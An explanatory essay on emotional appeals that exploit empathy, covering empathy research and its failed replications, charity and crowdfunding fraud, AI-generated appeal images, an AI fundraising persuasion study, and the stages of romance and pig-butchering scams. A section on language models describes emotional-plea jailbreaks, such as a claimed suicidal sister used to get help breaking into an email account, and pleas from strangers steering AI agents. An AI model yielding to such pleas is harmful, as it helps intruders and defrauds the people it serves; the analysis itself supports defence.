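# Emotional appeals that exploit empathy in people and in AI systems

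## What empathy is and how an emotional appeal exploits it

An emotional appeal is a request that tries to win agreement by arousing feelings such as pity, fear or guilt, instead of or alongside giving reasons. Charities use such appeals to raise money, lawyers to sway juries, and governments to win support for wars. Fraudsters use them too, because people who feel sorry for a stranger will often hand over money or do a favour they would otherwise refuse. Psychologists have studied for about half a century why people help when they hear a plea. People now make pleas to AI systems as well, and some researchers have proposed giving those systems empathy. Whether that would make the systems easier to exploit, and whether a person or a machine can feel sympathy without giving way to it, depends a good deal on what "empathy" means.

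### Four responses to one plea

The word "empathy" covers several things that can occur separately. A man on a railway platform, close to tears, might tell a woman that someone has stolen his wallet and that he needs £40 to reach his sick daughter in hospital.

The woman may feel some of his fear herself, which psychologists call emotional empathy. This requires some awareness that the fear started with him. A baby who cries because other babies in the room are crying has caught their distress without knowing it is theirs. The woman may also work out that he is frightened, ashamed of begging and anxious about the time, whether or not she feels any dread herself. This is cognitive empathy. The psychologist Paul Bloom, in an interview with Social Science Bites (2026), pointed out that a bully or a sadist can put it to terrible use, since understanding a person includes knowing how to hurt them.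 A swindler can exploit it too. If the man on the platform has no daughter, he needs to understand the woman well, but he doesn't need to share her feelings.

Empathic concern, by contrast, is the warmth she feels towards him and her wish that he should get to the hospital. The everyday word for it is "sympathy". In-Mind's *Altruism*, an article in an online psychology magazine, describes it as feeling for the other person rather than feeling as that person does. Their emotions need not match, and here he is terrified while she feels tender. *Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* explains that her emotion only has to fit his situation, so when things look bad for him, she feels something bad on his account. In the standard definition, the concern responds to the *perceived* welfare of someone in need, so a well-acted fraud can produce the same concern as a real need. Readers of novels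 even grieve for characters they know are invented.

Finally, she feels personal distress, which is her own discomfort at the sight of him. Her stomach knots and she wants the scene to stop. She could end this distress by giving him forty pounds or by walking to the far end of the platform, though walking away would not end her concern for him. A fraudster who relies on distress therefore has to keep the victim from leaving or hanging up.

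The wording of a plea can affect how people respond to it. *Emotion regulation of others' positive and negative emotions is related to distinct patterns of heart rate variability and situational empathy* describes a study in which Batson, Early and Salvarani played listeners a radio interview with a person in serious need. They told some listeners to stay detached, some to imagine the person's feelings, and some to imagine how they themselves would feel in that situation. Both groups that imagined feelings felt more empathy than the detached group, but those who imagined themselves in trouble also felt more personal distress. On this evidence, "what if it were your daughter?" causes more discomfort than "think what my daughter is going through", and the listener will want to be rid of that discomfort.

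### Whose sake people help for

Daniel Batson, the University of Kansas psychologist behind much of this research, proposed the empathy-altruism hypothesis, which holds that empathic concern motivates people to help another person for that person's sake, and not as a means to feeling better or looking good. Batson and Shaw's *Evidence for Altruism* (1991) contrasts this with psychology's long-standing assumption that people help others ultimately to benefit themselves. The main rival explanation is that helpers are relieving their own distress. If so, they should be just as content to leave as to help. Batson and colleagues tested this by having female students watch another student apparently receive electric shocks. When the experimenters led students to believe they resembled the victim, those students were more likely to offer to trade places with her, and most did so even when they were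 free to leave. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), Batson judged that 35 years of experiments had given the hypothesis quite strong support. Others have not accepted it. The psychologist Robert Cialdini and his co-authors argued that taking someone's perspective blurs the line between self and other, so that the helper is partly helping herself.

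Another rival explanation, that people help because they fear looking callous, has gained ground recently. Fultz and colleagues seemed to rule it out in 1986, when they found that empathy raised helping even among people who believed that nobody would know what they chose. But their two experiments had 22 and 32 participants, and McCauley and colleagues failed to reproduce the findings in a preregistered replication with 280 undergraduates, published in 2024. Yamamoto and Hashimoto (2026) then tested the explanation again with 100 Japanese students. Each student had ¥500 to divide with a recipient, who was in fact fictitious. Some students learned that the recipient had lost ¥400 in a lottery, and some believed that the recipient would find out how much they gave and which room they sat in. Students who expected the recipient to find this out gave an average of ¥318 to a recipient who had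 lost money and ¥192 to one who had not. Among students who expected to stay unknown, the loss made no reliable difference (¥210 against ¥229).

This result counts against Batson less than it first appears to, because both of the experiment's manipulation checks failed. The students who heard about the loss reported no more concern than the others, and those whose choice the recipient would learn reported no more thought for their reputation. Losing ¥400 is also a mild misfortune compared with receiving electric shocks. The study is decent evidence that disclosure changes what people give, but weak evidence about what they feel.

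Which theory is right matters more to someone designing a defence than to a fraudster, who gets paid either way. Letting people decide in private should weaken pressure that works through fear of disapproval, but it will not weaken a plea that works through concern.

### A child moved up the waiting list

Even if Batson is right that people often help for the other's sake, they may not help well. *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson, Klein, Highberger and Shaw, 1995) reports the best-known demonstration. In the second of its two experiments, participants listened to an interview with Sheri Summers, a bright ten-year-old with a terminal illness. She was on a waiting list for a drug that could not cure her but would make the rest of her life better. The experimenters told one group to listen objectively and the other to imagine how Sheri felt and try to feel the full impact of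 what she had been through. Participants then rated how well words such as "sympathetic", "warm" and "tender" described their own emotions. Finally, the experimenters let them choose whether to move Sheri up the list into a group that would get help at once. It was clear that moving her would make other dying children, who had waited longer or were in greater need, wait even longer.

Of those who had imagined Sheri's feelings, 73% moved her up the list, compared with one-third of those who had listened objectively. Both groups heard the same interview and knew the same facts about the list, but they had listened differently. The one-third figure comes from Bloom's book *Against Empathy*, which argues against relying on shared feeling in moral decisions, as quoted in Hot Air's *Why empathy is bad* (2016).

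In the paper's other experiment, participants acted as supervisors and assigned other people to tasks. Some received a message about one worker's troubles, along with instructions meant to arouse empathy for her, and these supervisors were more likely to favour her. Those who favoured her still agreed with everyone else that favouritism was less fair and less moral. They acted against a principle they still accepted, which suggests that knowing a rule may not be enough to make people keep it.

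Sheri was fictional, but putting her ahead of needier children would have been just as unfair if she had been real. Sympathy can therefore lead people to help unfairly even when nobody deceives them. It may also have mattered that Sheri had a name and a voice and the children she displaced did not. Psychologists call the tendency to give more to one specific victim the identifiable victim effect.

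The experiment provides limited evidence because its sample was small and consisted of American undergraduates. Its questionnaire measured sympathy and compassion, so the results concern empathic concern and offer little direct evidence about shared feeling. A 2020 meta-analysis by McAuliffe and colleagues, which Yamamoto and Hashimoto cite, also found that instructions to take someone's perspective do not reliably raise empathic concern above the level of people who get no such instructions. If that holds here, the gap between 73% and one-third may owe more to the instruction to stay objective, which dampened a response people would otherwise have had, than to the instruction to take Sheri's perspective. An ordinary person who hears her interview with no instructions would then already be close to the group that was more willing to move her up the queue, and staying objective would take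 effort.

Experiments with money give conflicting answers on how far induced empathy changes behaviour. In *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions*, participants who had seen images of a suffering recipient gave away over 70% of their money, compared with about half without the empathy induction. *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity in a Monetarily Incentivized Dictator Game* reports no such effect. Its 474 participants could keep €8 of €10 or split the sum equally with a stranger, and a perspective-taking exercise raised their empathy but did not change their choices. The sample was large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the missing effect. One plausible reason for the conflict is that seeing someone suffer gives people a specific target for their concern, which an unknown recipient does not provide. If so, empathy is strongest when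 people can see a particular person suffering, which is the situation a skilled appeal tries to create.

This also happens outside money and medicine. Lupoli, Oveis and colleagues (2017) had participants give feedback to the writer of a poor essay, and found that inducing compassion for the writer made them more likely to tell kind lies about the essay. Batson and Ahmad (2009) write in *Empathy-induced altruism* that when people have to choose between a common good and one person they feel for, altruism can sometimes threaten the common good more than selfishness does.

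### Evidence of need, and pressure to act

A plea provides evidence of a need and puts pressure on the listener to meet it. The man's tears make it more likely that something is wrong, and the woman learns from his story what would put it right. The plea also makes refusal unpleasant and compliance attractive, whether or not the story is true. In an honest appeal, the pressure is roughly in proportion to the evidence, so the strength of the feeling is a fair guide to the size of the need. But anyone can add pressure without adding evidence, through better acting, a photograph or a tighter deadline.

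Emotion by itself therefore does not make an appeal exploitative. A hospice that shows donors a dying patient is telling them something true, and pity is a fitting response. Better signs of exploitation are whether the story is false and whether the appeal leaves no room to check it. The hospice gives its registration number, and donors can give next week instead of today. The man on the platform may say that his train leaves in four minutes, that his phone is dead and that he is hurt she would even ask.

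Neither feature is always conclusive. Real emergencies are urgent too, and a father with a dying child may have no time for questions. A patient forger can set up a fake charity with a convincing website and invite everyone to inspect it. But if someone could easily allow a check and works to prevent it, that is evidence against their story.

### A constructed example of the threshold

A little arithmetic shows where the damage comes from. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Let *p* be the chance that a plea is genuine, *B* the good that help does if it is, and *C* the harm that help does if it is not. Helping is worth it on average when

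*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*,

which is the same as saying that *p* must exceed *C*/(*B* + *C*). With *B* = 100 and *C* = 50, the threshold is 50/150, or one-third. The woman on the platform should pay if she thinks there is better than a one-in-three chance that the man is honest. Generosity towards strangers is sensible on these numbers even when most of them are probably lying.

Now suppose his tears double the benefit she feels she would be doing, from 100 to 200, while the real benefit stays at 100. Her threshold drops to 50/250, or 0.2. If the true chance is 0.25, the gift looks to her like an expected gain of 0.25 × 200 − 0.75 × 50, or 12.5. In fact it is worth 0.25 × 100 − 0.75 × 50, an expected loss of 12.5. She judges the odds correctly but pays because she overestimates the benefit. The doubling is an assumption, but the British Psychological Society's *The psychology of altruism* supports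 the direction of the effect, reporting that the more people care about someone, the more they will put up with to help.

Feeling less would lead her into error too, because she would refuse people she should help. If she felt only half the real benefit, her threshold would rise to 0.5, and she would turn away a man whose chance of being honest was 0.4, at an expected loss of 10.

Checking the story changes the calculation more than any adjustment to her feelings. Suppose she can phone the hospital, the call always reveals the truth, and *k* is the burden of making it in time and awkwardness. She then pays only in the genuine cases, which is worth 0.25 × 100 − *k*, or 25 − *k*. If *k* is less than 25, checking is better than both paying blindly and refusing outright. The four-minute train is so useful to a liar because it makes *k* look enormous.

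So far *p* has been fixed, but in practice it changes. Helping is worthwhile as long as there are fewer than *B*/*C* false pleas for each genuine one. That limit is two with the real numbers and four with the inflated ones. When *p* is 0.25, there are three false pleas for each genuine one. Since every grant to a faker encourages others, the number of fakers should grow as long as people moved by the pleas keep giving. By the time there are four false pleas for each genuine one, *p* has fallen to 0.2 and each gift loses 20 on average. Past that point, even soft-hearted people start refusing, and a father whose daughter really is in hospital gets nothing either.

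Sheri's case does not fit this formula. Her listeners had no reason to doubt her, so for them *p* was close to 1. The harm to the other children came from a genuine plea, so a defence against lies would not have protected them.

### Language models, refusals, jailbreaks and agents

Similar questions arise for AI systems. A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, then on examples and ratings of good answers so that it responds like a helpful assistant. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained this way. This training doesn't settle whether a model feels anything. But human writing is full of pleas and of people responding to them, so a model can learn the pattern of a sympathetic response whether or not it feels anything. Whether an emotional appeal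 can exploit a model depends on the model's behaviour, specifically on whether a sad story changes what it will do.

Developers train models to refuse requests they consider harmful, such as those for instructions for making a weapon, and a business that deploys a model can add prohibitions of its own. The model generates a refusal in the same way as any other reply, from everything in the conversation so far, so a change in the conversation can change whether it refuses. A jailbreak is an input that exploits this to get help the model would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks are strings of gibberish or elaborate role-plays, and others are pleas. For example, a user whom a chatbot has refused to help break into someone's email account might reply that the account belongs to his sister, that she has stopped answering her phone and that he is afraid she will kill herself.

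He might be telling the truth, but a chatbot with no access to anything outside the conversation cannot phone a hospital to check. The woman on the platform also decides about only one man, while a model's tendency to give way to a certain story works as a policy towards everyone who types it. The relevant *p* is the share of those people who are telling the truth. Once a wording succeeds, others can easily copy it without having to cry convincingly, so fakes can multiply faster than they would on a railway platform.

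An emotional appeal can do even more harm when the model is an AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools such as email or a file system. An agent can read messages, run programs, move files or make purchases on someone's behalf. When a plea sways a chatbot, somebody still has to use the text it produces, but an agent may already have spent the money. The plea can also come from someone other than the person the agent works for, since an agent that handles a company's inbox reads messages from strangers.

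## Charity appeals built on one child, and charity fraud

Charities often build an appeal around one child because fundraisers believe that donors give more to a person they can picture than to a large group in need. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, ran the best-known test of that belief. They approached people sitting alone on a university campus in Pennsylvania and paid them five one-dollar bills to fill in a survey about technology. They then invited each person by letter to donate any part of the money to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger. Others gave only figures, such as the 11 million people in Ethiopia who needed food immediately. A third version had both.

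People who read only about Rokia gave $2.38 on average, and people who read only the figures gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, not significantly more than people who read only the figures. Adding the figures to Rokia's story cut the average gift by 40%, even though they gave readers more reasons to donate.

In another of the paper's experiments, half of the 121 participants first read a short lesson on the identifiable victim effect, which gave the example of "Baby Jessica", a Texan toddler who fell down a well in 1987 and drew over $700,000 in donations. The lesson narrowed the gap between the two appeals, mainly by reducing gifts to Rokia, which averaged $2.83 without the lesson and $1.36 with it. Gifts in response to the figures hardly differed ($1.17 and $1.26).

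Participants might have taken the lesson as a hint that they were about to give too much. To check this, Small and colleagues told some people that donors give "more" to specific victims and others that donors give "less" to statistics, and the wording made no difference. They also changed how people were thinking without mentioning the bias. People who had just done arithmetic gave less to Rokia than people who had just described their feelings about words such as "baby", while gifts in response to statistics did not reliably differ between the two groups. The researchers concluded that deliberate thought reduces sympathy for a single victim but does not create sympathy for large numbers of victims. Listening objectively may have had a similar effect on the people who decided whether to move Sheri Summers up the waiting list.

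One result fits this account badly. In the experiment with the lesson, participants also rated how upset, touched and sympathetic they felt, and those who read about Rokia did not report reliably stronger feelings than those who read the figures. Feelings did predict gifts most closely among people who read about Rokia without the lesson (a correlation of .55, against .33 to .39 in the other groups), but each group had only about 30 people, so this difference is only suggestive.

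Small and colleagues claimed only that people value lives inconsistently. They did not claim that people give Rokia too much or the others too little, because there is no formula for how much a person ought to give to a hungry child. A charity might reasonably keep the inconsistency if the alternative is that everyone gives less.

### Why one child might raise more than a million

The usual explanation is vividness. A name, an age and a face let a donor picture someone clearly, which arouses sympathy. *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* describes this as a chain in which identification leads to a coherent mental image, then to sympathy, and then to the gift.

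Another explanation is that people respond to the proportion of a group that is affected. Ten deaths seem a catastrophe in a village of 200 but get little notice in a country of many millions. A single child is the whole of her own group, so a donor who gives her five dollars seems to have solved the entire problem, whereas the same gift to 11 million hungry people seems to achieve almost nothing. According to *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, as the number of victims grows, donors think their gift will achieve less and expect to feel less regret if they keep the money.

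Neither explanation easily accounts for the results of a field experiment by Small and Loewenstein (2003), reported in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*. They asked people to help Habitat for Humanity, a housing charity, build a home for a needy family. Some people learned that the family "has been selected" and others that it "will be selected". Nobody learned which family it was, so neither group had a face to picture, and both were helping one family from the same pool. People still gave more when the family had already been chosen. If that result is sound, knowing that a particular person is waiting for help is enough to make donors give more, even if they know nothing else about that person.

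Psychic numbing is the claim that feeling weakens as the number of victims grows. Paul Slovic, the psychologist most associated with the idea, who also worked on the Rokia experiments, proposed that feeling is strongest for one victim, already weaker for two, and collapses once the victims become a statistic. Some researchers add that people numb themselves by turning their attention away from large groups whose suffering would overwhelm them. Numbing would then be partly a way of escaping personal distress.

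The standard example is Alan Kurdi, a Syrian toddler who drowned in September 2015 while his family was trying to reach Greece. A photograph of his body on a Turkish beach was published around the world. By then the war in Syria had killed hundreds of thousands of people. Slovic and several Swedish colleagues later examined gifts to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees and found that daily donations were more than fifty times as high in the week after the photograph appeared as in the week before. Within about six weeks most of that increase had disappeared, though the war and the drownings continued.

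The surge was real, but it is weak evidence for the theory. The photograph appeared when refugees were arriving in Europe in record numbers and the news covered little else, and nobody can know how much Swedes would have given that week without it. The surge is also a poor guide to ordinary appeals, since millions of photographs of suffering children have had no such effect.

### What happened when researchers repeated the experiments

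The experimental evidence has weakened a great deal since the Rokia study. A 2016 meta-analysis pooled 41 comparisons from 13 articles and found an average correlation of .05 between identifying a victim and how much people gave or said they would give. This means identification accounted for a quarter of one per cent of the variation in giving. The effect was larger when the appeal showed a single victim (.10), and it disappeared or reversed when the appeal identified a group. It was also larger with a photograph than without one (.07 against .01), though that difference could easily be due to chance.

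Even .05 may be too high. Journals have tended to publish experiments that find an effect and leave out those that don't, so an average of published results can show an effect where none exists. The meta-analysts checked for this bias and found little cause for concern. Maximilian Maier and colleagues later reanalysed the same data with methods that correct for publication bias and estimated the effect at .002. They calculated that the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. The three largest studies in the set, one of which had 12,802 participants, all found effects close to zero.

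Maier and colleagues also repeated the Rokia experiment. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists theirs as the only attempt and records it as a failure. They estimated that identifying the victim explained none of the variation in giving, with an upper limit of 0.3%.

Another team repeated an influential 2005 study by the Israeli psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov. In the original, just over a hundred students read about either one sick child or eight who needed an expensive drug, with or without names and photographs. They were most willing to pay for a single child they could identify. The new team recruited 2,003 Americans, kept 1,835 after exclusions, and used slightly distorted versions of the original photographs. They found no advantage for one child over eight or for an identified child over an anonymous one, and no meaningful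 interaction between the two factors. People reported about as much distress and concern for eight children as for one. Only the children's nationality made a difference, with participants offering less money and reporting less concern for Russian children than for American ones.

Defenders of the effect can reply that the 1,835 Americans imagined giving from a hypothetical five dollars, which cost them nothing, and that reading a survey on a screen is unlike holding a letter and five real banknotes. The scale may also have hidden an effect, since 36% of the people who saw American children chose the maximum and could not have gone higher. Field studies in the 2016 meta-analysis also showed a larger effect (.13) than the average.

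Vu, Molho and colleagues (2024) address much of this in *Giving (in) to help an identified person*, because their participants gave real money to real children. The paper is also a registered report, which means the journal accepted the plan before anyone knew the results, so a null finding would not go unpublished. Across two experiments with 3,671 people, participants chose between an option that paid them more and one that did more for a child in need. In one experiment, the researchers matched each participant with a child either before or after the choice, as in the housing appeal. In the other, some participants saw the child's name, age, nationality and photograph. When people knew what their choice would do for the child, neither kind of identification made them more generous. The choice had only two options, so the experiments might have missed a small change in how much people wanted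 to give, but they should have picked up an effect as large as the one in the Rokia study.

Vu and colleagues found that some people help only when they cannot avoid knowing the consequences. They hid the effect on the child from some participants, who could choose to uncover it. When the child was anonymous or not yet chosen, these participants made fewer generous choices than those who saw the consequences from the start. This part of the experiment followed a well-known game in which most people gave up a dollar so that a stranger would get four more, but fewer did so when they could avoid learning what the stranger would get. Some apparent generosity is therefore reluctance to look selfish, even to oneself. Fundraisers who make a plea hard to avoid may owe part of their success to this reluctance, whether or not the plea includes a named child.

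Tests closer to ordinary fundraising give the effect little more support. *The elusive power of the individual victim* compared appeals focused on one victim with those focused on many and found no difference. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, describes a review by René Bekkers and colleagues in Amsterdam that has not yet been peer reviewed. The review found that the effect had failed to appear in field experiments and in a registered report. This greatly weakens the objection about online surveys and imaginary money.

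*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports a series of studies in which identifying a child made people feel more but did not make them more willing to donate. In one study, a letter from the parents of a child who had died of cancer moved readers more than a description of a hospital's work, but made them less willing to give. These results may help explain why the idea that identifying a child increases donations has lasted. A fundraiser who judges an appeal by how much it moves colleagues could go on believing in the effect for years.

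Several related findings still hold. Donors who feel more concern tend to give more, although a photograph does not reliably produce that concern. Asking people directly, matching their gifts and "unit asking" all raise money. Unit asking means asking people how much they would give to help one child before asking how much they would give to help a whole group. It uses the single child as a unit to multiply and does not depend on donors seeing her face. In the repeat of Kogut and Ritov's study, people still offered about as much for eight children as for one, which is hard to justify. But there is no longer good evidence that a named and photographed child will reliably raise more than the facts do.

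### Real patients and diverted money

A suffering child may still be useful to a fraudster despite these results. In the Rokia experiments and those modelled on them, researchers compared two honest appeals for a real charity. An unknown fundraiser must first convince people that anybody is in need, and a name and a photograph probably help with that, even if they don't increase sympathy or make the gift seem to do more good.

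Fraudsters can exploit empathy without inventing a victim. In May 2015, the US Federal Trade Commission and authorities from all fifty states and the District of Columbia sued Cancer Fund of America and three related charities: Cancer Support Services, Children's Cancer Fund of America and the Breast Cancer Society. James Reynolds Sr., members of his family and their associates ran the charities. According to the complaint, the four charities took more than $187 million from donors between 2008 and 2012. In calls and letters, they told people that the money would buy pain medication, drive patients to chemotherapy and pay for hospice care.

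The complaint alleged that most of the money went to the people running the charities and to the fundraising companies they hired. Those companies often kept 85% or more of each gift. Some of what remained paid for cars, college tuition, gym memberships, luxury cruises, concert tickets and subscriptions to dating sites. The charities also gave jobs to relatives and friends.

A donor who looked up the accounts would not have seen this. The charities reported more than $223 million in donated goods they claimed to be sending abroad, which made their income and charitable work look far larger and their fundraising costs modest by comparison. The regulators said the charities had merely passed along goods that others had donated and others would distribute. Bekkers and colleagues list low overheads among the few things that reliably increase giving, so the false accounts imitated the evidence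 careful donors look for.

Two of the charities and three executives settled when the regulators filed the case. Reynolds and the other two charities settled in March 2016, with a judgment of about $75.8 million, far more than they could pay. The settlements closed the charities and barred Reynolds from charity work. Because the defendants settled, the allegations never went to trial.

Many people with cancer did need money for medicine and transport. A donor who met one of them would have confirmed that the need was real and still lost her money. Phoning the hospital settles the matter for the woman on the platform, but it does not help here. The donor would have to find out where the money goes. If a fundraising company keeps 85 cents of every dollar, at most 15 cents can reach a patient, even when everybody else is honest. Donors are not wrong to feel sympathy for the patients, but it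 is a mistake to let that sympathy replace a judgement about the people collecting the money.

### Invented victims and generated pictures

Crowdfunding makes it easier to invent the need itself, because anyone can open a page in a few minutes and does not have to file financial accounts. In November 2017 Kate McClure and Mark D'Amico, a couple from New Jersey, set up a GoFundMe page for Johnny Bobbitt, a homeless veteran. They wrote that McClure had run out of petrol in Philadelphia at night and that Bobbitt had spent his last $20 on fuel for her. About 14,000 people gave more than $400,000.

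Bobbitt was in fact a homeless veteran, but he and the couple had made up the rescue. The fraud came to light only because he sued the couple in 2018 for keeping most of the money. Prosecutors then found messages in which McClure told a friend that the story was invented, and all three pleaded guilty to criminal charges. GoFundMe refunded the donors. A reporter who checked whether Bobbitt existed would have found him, and he would have confirmed the story. The page appealed to gratitude as well as pity, since it let donors reward a man for a kindness that was also invented.

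Image generators let fraudsters make an appeal without a real person to feature in it. After the earthquakes in Turkey and Syria in February 2023, fraudsters on social media asked for cryptocurrency alongside an AI-generated picture of a firefighter holding a rescued child. The firefighter had six fingers on one hand. Newer generators make this mistake much less often, so counting fingers is no longer a useful check. A reverse image search can often expose a stolen photograph by finding where it first appeared, but it is less help with a generated image, which may have no earlier original.

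Genuine charities use such pictures too. By late 2025 Arsenii Alenichev, a researcher at the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp, had collected more than a hundred AI-generated images of extreme poverty from social media campaigns, some of them run by aid organisations. Charities have decent reasons to use these images, since photographers are expensive and a starving child cannot meaningfully consent to become the face of a campaign. In these cases the need is real and the money may well reach it, but the child in the picture does not exist. This is less serious than theft, but it makes photographs less useful to donors trying to distinguish honest charities from dishonest ones, because either could have generated them. And if identified victims raise as little extra money as the replications suggest, the charity is giving up some of its credibility for little extra income.

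### A fundraiser that is an AI system

Language models can now make charity appeals too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model with 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a British fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each of 2,888 participants had a text conversation, typically about ten minutes long, with the model, with a canvasser or, in a comparison group, with an AI system about a non-political topic. Participants did not learn whether the other party was human. Afterwards they could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

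The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People who talked to it gave about 21 pence more than the comparison group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. The model was therefore more than three times as effective, with a gap of 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). It persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

The canvassers received £140 an hour and could win prizes of up to £1,000, so they had good reason to try. But they normally work by talking to people, and here they had to type and could not paste in prepared text, so they may have been much less persuasive than they are in person. The result shows that the model was better at raising small sums in writing, and much online fraud is also carried out in writing.

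Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the model to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, not to arouse pity. This approach had worked well in their earlier research on political action. Information might therefore explain the gap, and three other experiments in the same paper, in which AI systems and people tried to change opinions on political issues, also suggest this. The AI systems wrote far longer replies, with about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the number of claims a persuader made closely predicted how far opinions moved. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human speed and length, the systems did no better than coached champion debaters.

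Those experiments measured opinions, and the researchers did not run a slowed-down version of the donation experiment. They note earlier evidence that conversations dense with information are good at changing opinions but less effective at moving people to political action. The donors' ratings also do not establish whether emotion or information persuaded them. Donors scored the model above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques in the survey, including how much it stirred their emotions, and also found it more empathetic. The largest differences were in helping them plan how to give and in leading them from small commitments to larger ones, followed by information about impact. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who have just given money may rate everything about the conversation highly. Separating the effects of emotion and information would require repeating the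 experiment with one version of the model that tells a child's story and another that gives only facts.

The effect did not last. When the researchers offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked to the model did not give significantly more than the comparison group. That matters to a charity that wants monthly donors, but not to a fraudster who needs only one payment. False claims may also serve the fraudster as well as true ones. In the experiments on political opinions, people could barely tell which persuaders were making things up, and inaccurate claims were associated with changes of opinion about as strongly as accurate ones. A fake charity could therefore use a chatbot to explain, with precise figures, how many meals each pound will buy, instead of showing a photograph of a starving child.

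## Romance and pig-butchering scams

Romance scammers feign a relationship with someone for weeks or months and then use it to obtain money, often repeatedly. In the older version, they appeal to pity by inventing crises, such as a hospital bill or a frozen bank account. In the newer version, the pig-butchering scam, they rely mostly on trust and steer the victim into a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. The name compares the victim to a pig fattened before slaughter, and some researchers say "romance-baiting" instead because they find the comparison dehumanising.

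### Anne and the false Brad Pitt

In January 2025 the French television channel TF1 broadcast an interview with Anne, a 53-year-old interior designer who had lost €830,000 to people posing as the actor Brad Pitt. Almost as soon as she joined Instagram in February 2023, someone claiming to be Pitt's mother wrote to her that Pitt needed a woman like her. The next day "Pitt" wrote too. Anne was suspicious, but she knew little about social media and he was attentive. They kept writing to each other, and she fell in love with him.

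Anne first paid €9,000 for customs charges on luxury gifts that "Pitt" said he had sent her. He said he could not pay the charges himself because his divorce from Angelina Jolie had frozen his accounts. Later he told her he had kidney cancer and needed money for treatment, and he sent pictures of himself in a hospital bed. Anne searched for the pictures online and found no copies, so she concluded that he had taken them just for her. The fraudsters had made them with an image generator.

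Anne had survived cancer herself, and she said afterwards that she had thought she might be saving a man's life. During these months she divorced her husband, a wealthy businessman, and sent the fraudsters the €775,000 she received in the settlement. Her daughter spent more than a year trying to talk her out of it. When magazines printed photographs of the real Pitt with a new girlfriend, the fraudsters sent Anne a fake news bulletin in which an AI-generated presenter announced Pitt's relationship with Anne. That reassured her for a while. She broke off contact in the summer of 2024, after the real couple appeared in public together. Someone calling himself an FBI agent then tried to get more money out of her, and she went to the police.

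Most of this comes from Anne's own account, and few victims lose so much or are deceived by someone posing as such a famous person. Almost anyone would refuse a stranger who wrote to ask for €100,000 for cancer treatment. But Anne had spent months getting to know the supposed patient before she heard about the cancer, and pity for someone she loved was much harder to resist.

### The stages of the fraud

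The psychologist Monica Whitty interviewed victims of romance scams and published a model of the scams' stages in 2013. The first stage is the victim's wish for an ideal partner, which precedes any contact. The victim then sees a profile that seems to match, and after a period of grooming the fraudster repeatedly asks for money. Some fraudsters also draw the victim into sexual acts on camera, and many victims face another fraud after the first is discovered.

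For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked in scam operations between 2022 and 2025. They divide pig-butchering into "Hook" (first contact), "Line" (building trust) and "Sinker" (taking the money). The interviews show how workers carry out the stages that the victims Whitty studied experienced.

The fake profile appeals to hope, usually of love or friendship. One woman whom traffickers had forced to work as a scammer in Myanmar played a successful businesswoman in her thirties who longed for love. Her character worked in the beauty industry because most men would not ask much about it, and seemed too well off to be after anyone's money. Workers send opening messages in bulk, often pretending to have reached a wrong number, then collect facts about anyone who replies, including their job, family,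 daily schedule and investing experience. Their teams drop people who have little money, answer rarely or keep raising doubts, so the people who reach the later stages are not representative of everyone who got the first message.

Intense contact then builds attachment. Workers write every day, share invented histories and adopt the victim's interests. Much of what they send is scripted. A Malaysian survivor told the researchers that he and his colleagues copied and pasted dialogue, and that their trainers taught them to provide "emotional value" and to use a personality test to manage each target. Workers are using cognitive empathy here, since the script helps them understand what a lonely person wants to hear without feeling anything for that person. Invented hardships in the character's past also arouse some sympathy before anyone asks for money.

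Isolation usually begins when the fraudster asks to move to an encrypted messaging app for the sake of privacy. The request seems natural to a victim who has become attached, because couples do want privacy. The move also takes the conversation away from the dating site or social network, which might have detected the fraud. Friends and relatives could still check the story, but only if the victim is willing to tell them about it.

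The fraudster then makes a small request, which shows whether the victim will pay and gets the victim used to paying. The crisis version relies on sympathy mixed with attachment, as with Anne's customs charges, while pig-butchering relies on hope of gain. The pig-butchering victim puts in a modest sum, sees it grow on the screen and may even withdraw some of it. A careful person might well test an investment this way. The test seems to succeed because the fraudsters control the platform and are willing to pay out small sums to get much larger ones.

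Romance and pig-butchering scams often differ in how they get the victim to pay. A romance scammer who claims to be in a crisis relies on the victim's sympathy and fear of losing them. Ignoring the messages doesn't end the distress, because the victim still imagines someone they love dying alone. A pig-butchering scammer poses as a friend who talks about her own profits, offers to teach the victim to trade, and lets him invest his money in what looks like his own account. Even someone who has learned to distrust sad stories may not be suspicious, because she doesn't seem to want anything and he thinks he is accepting help. He pays because he trusts her and hopes to profit.

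Scam operations treat deceiving victims as skilled work. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims and built trust with them. Once a victim was ready to invest, these staff had to pass the conversation to senior staff.

To get repeated payments, scammers rely increasingly on victims' fear of loss. The IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026) describes fraudsters who urged victims to take out loans and borrow from friends and family. When a victim tries to withdraw the money, the fraudsters demand a tax or a fee, or say the account has been frozen. Two victims interviewed for WRTV's *Crypto balances skyrocketed, but cashing out was impossible* started with small investments that appeared to multiply almost immediately on a screen the fraudsters controlled.

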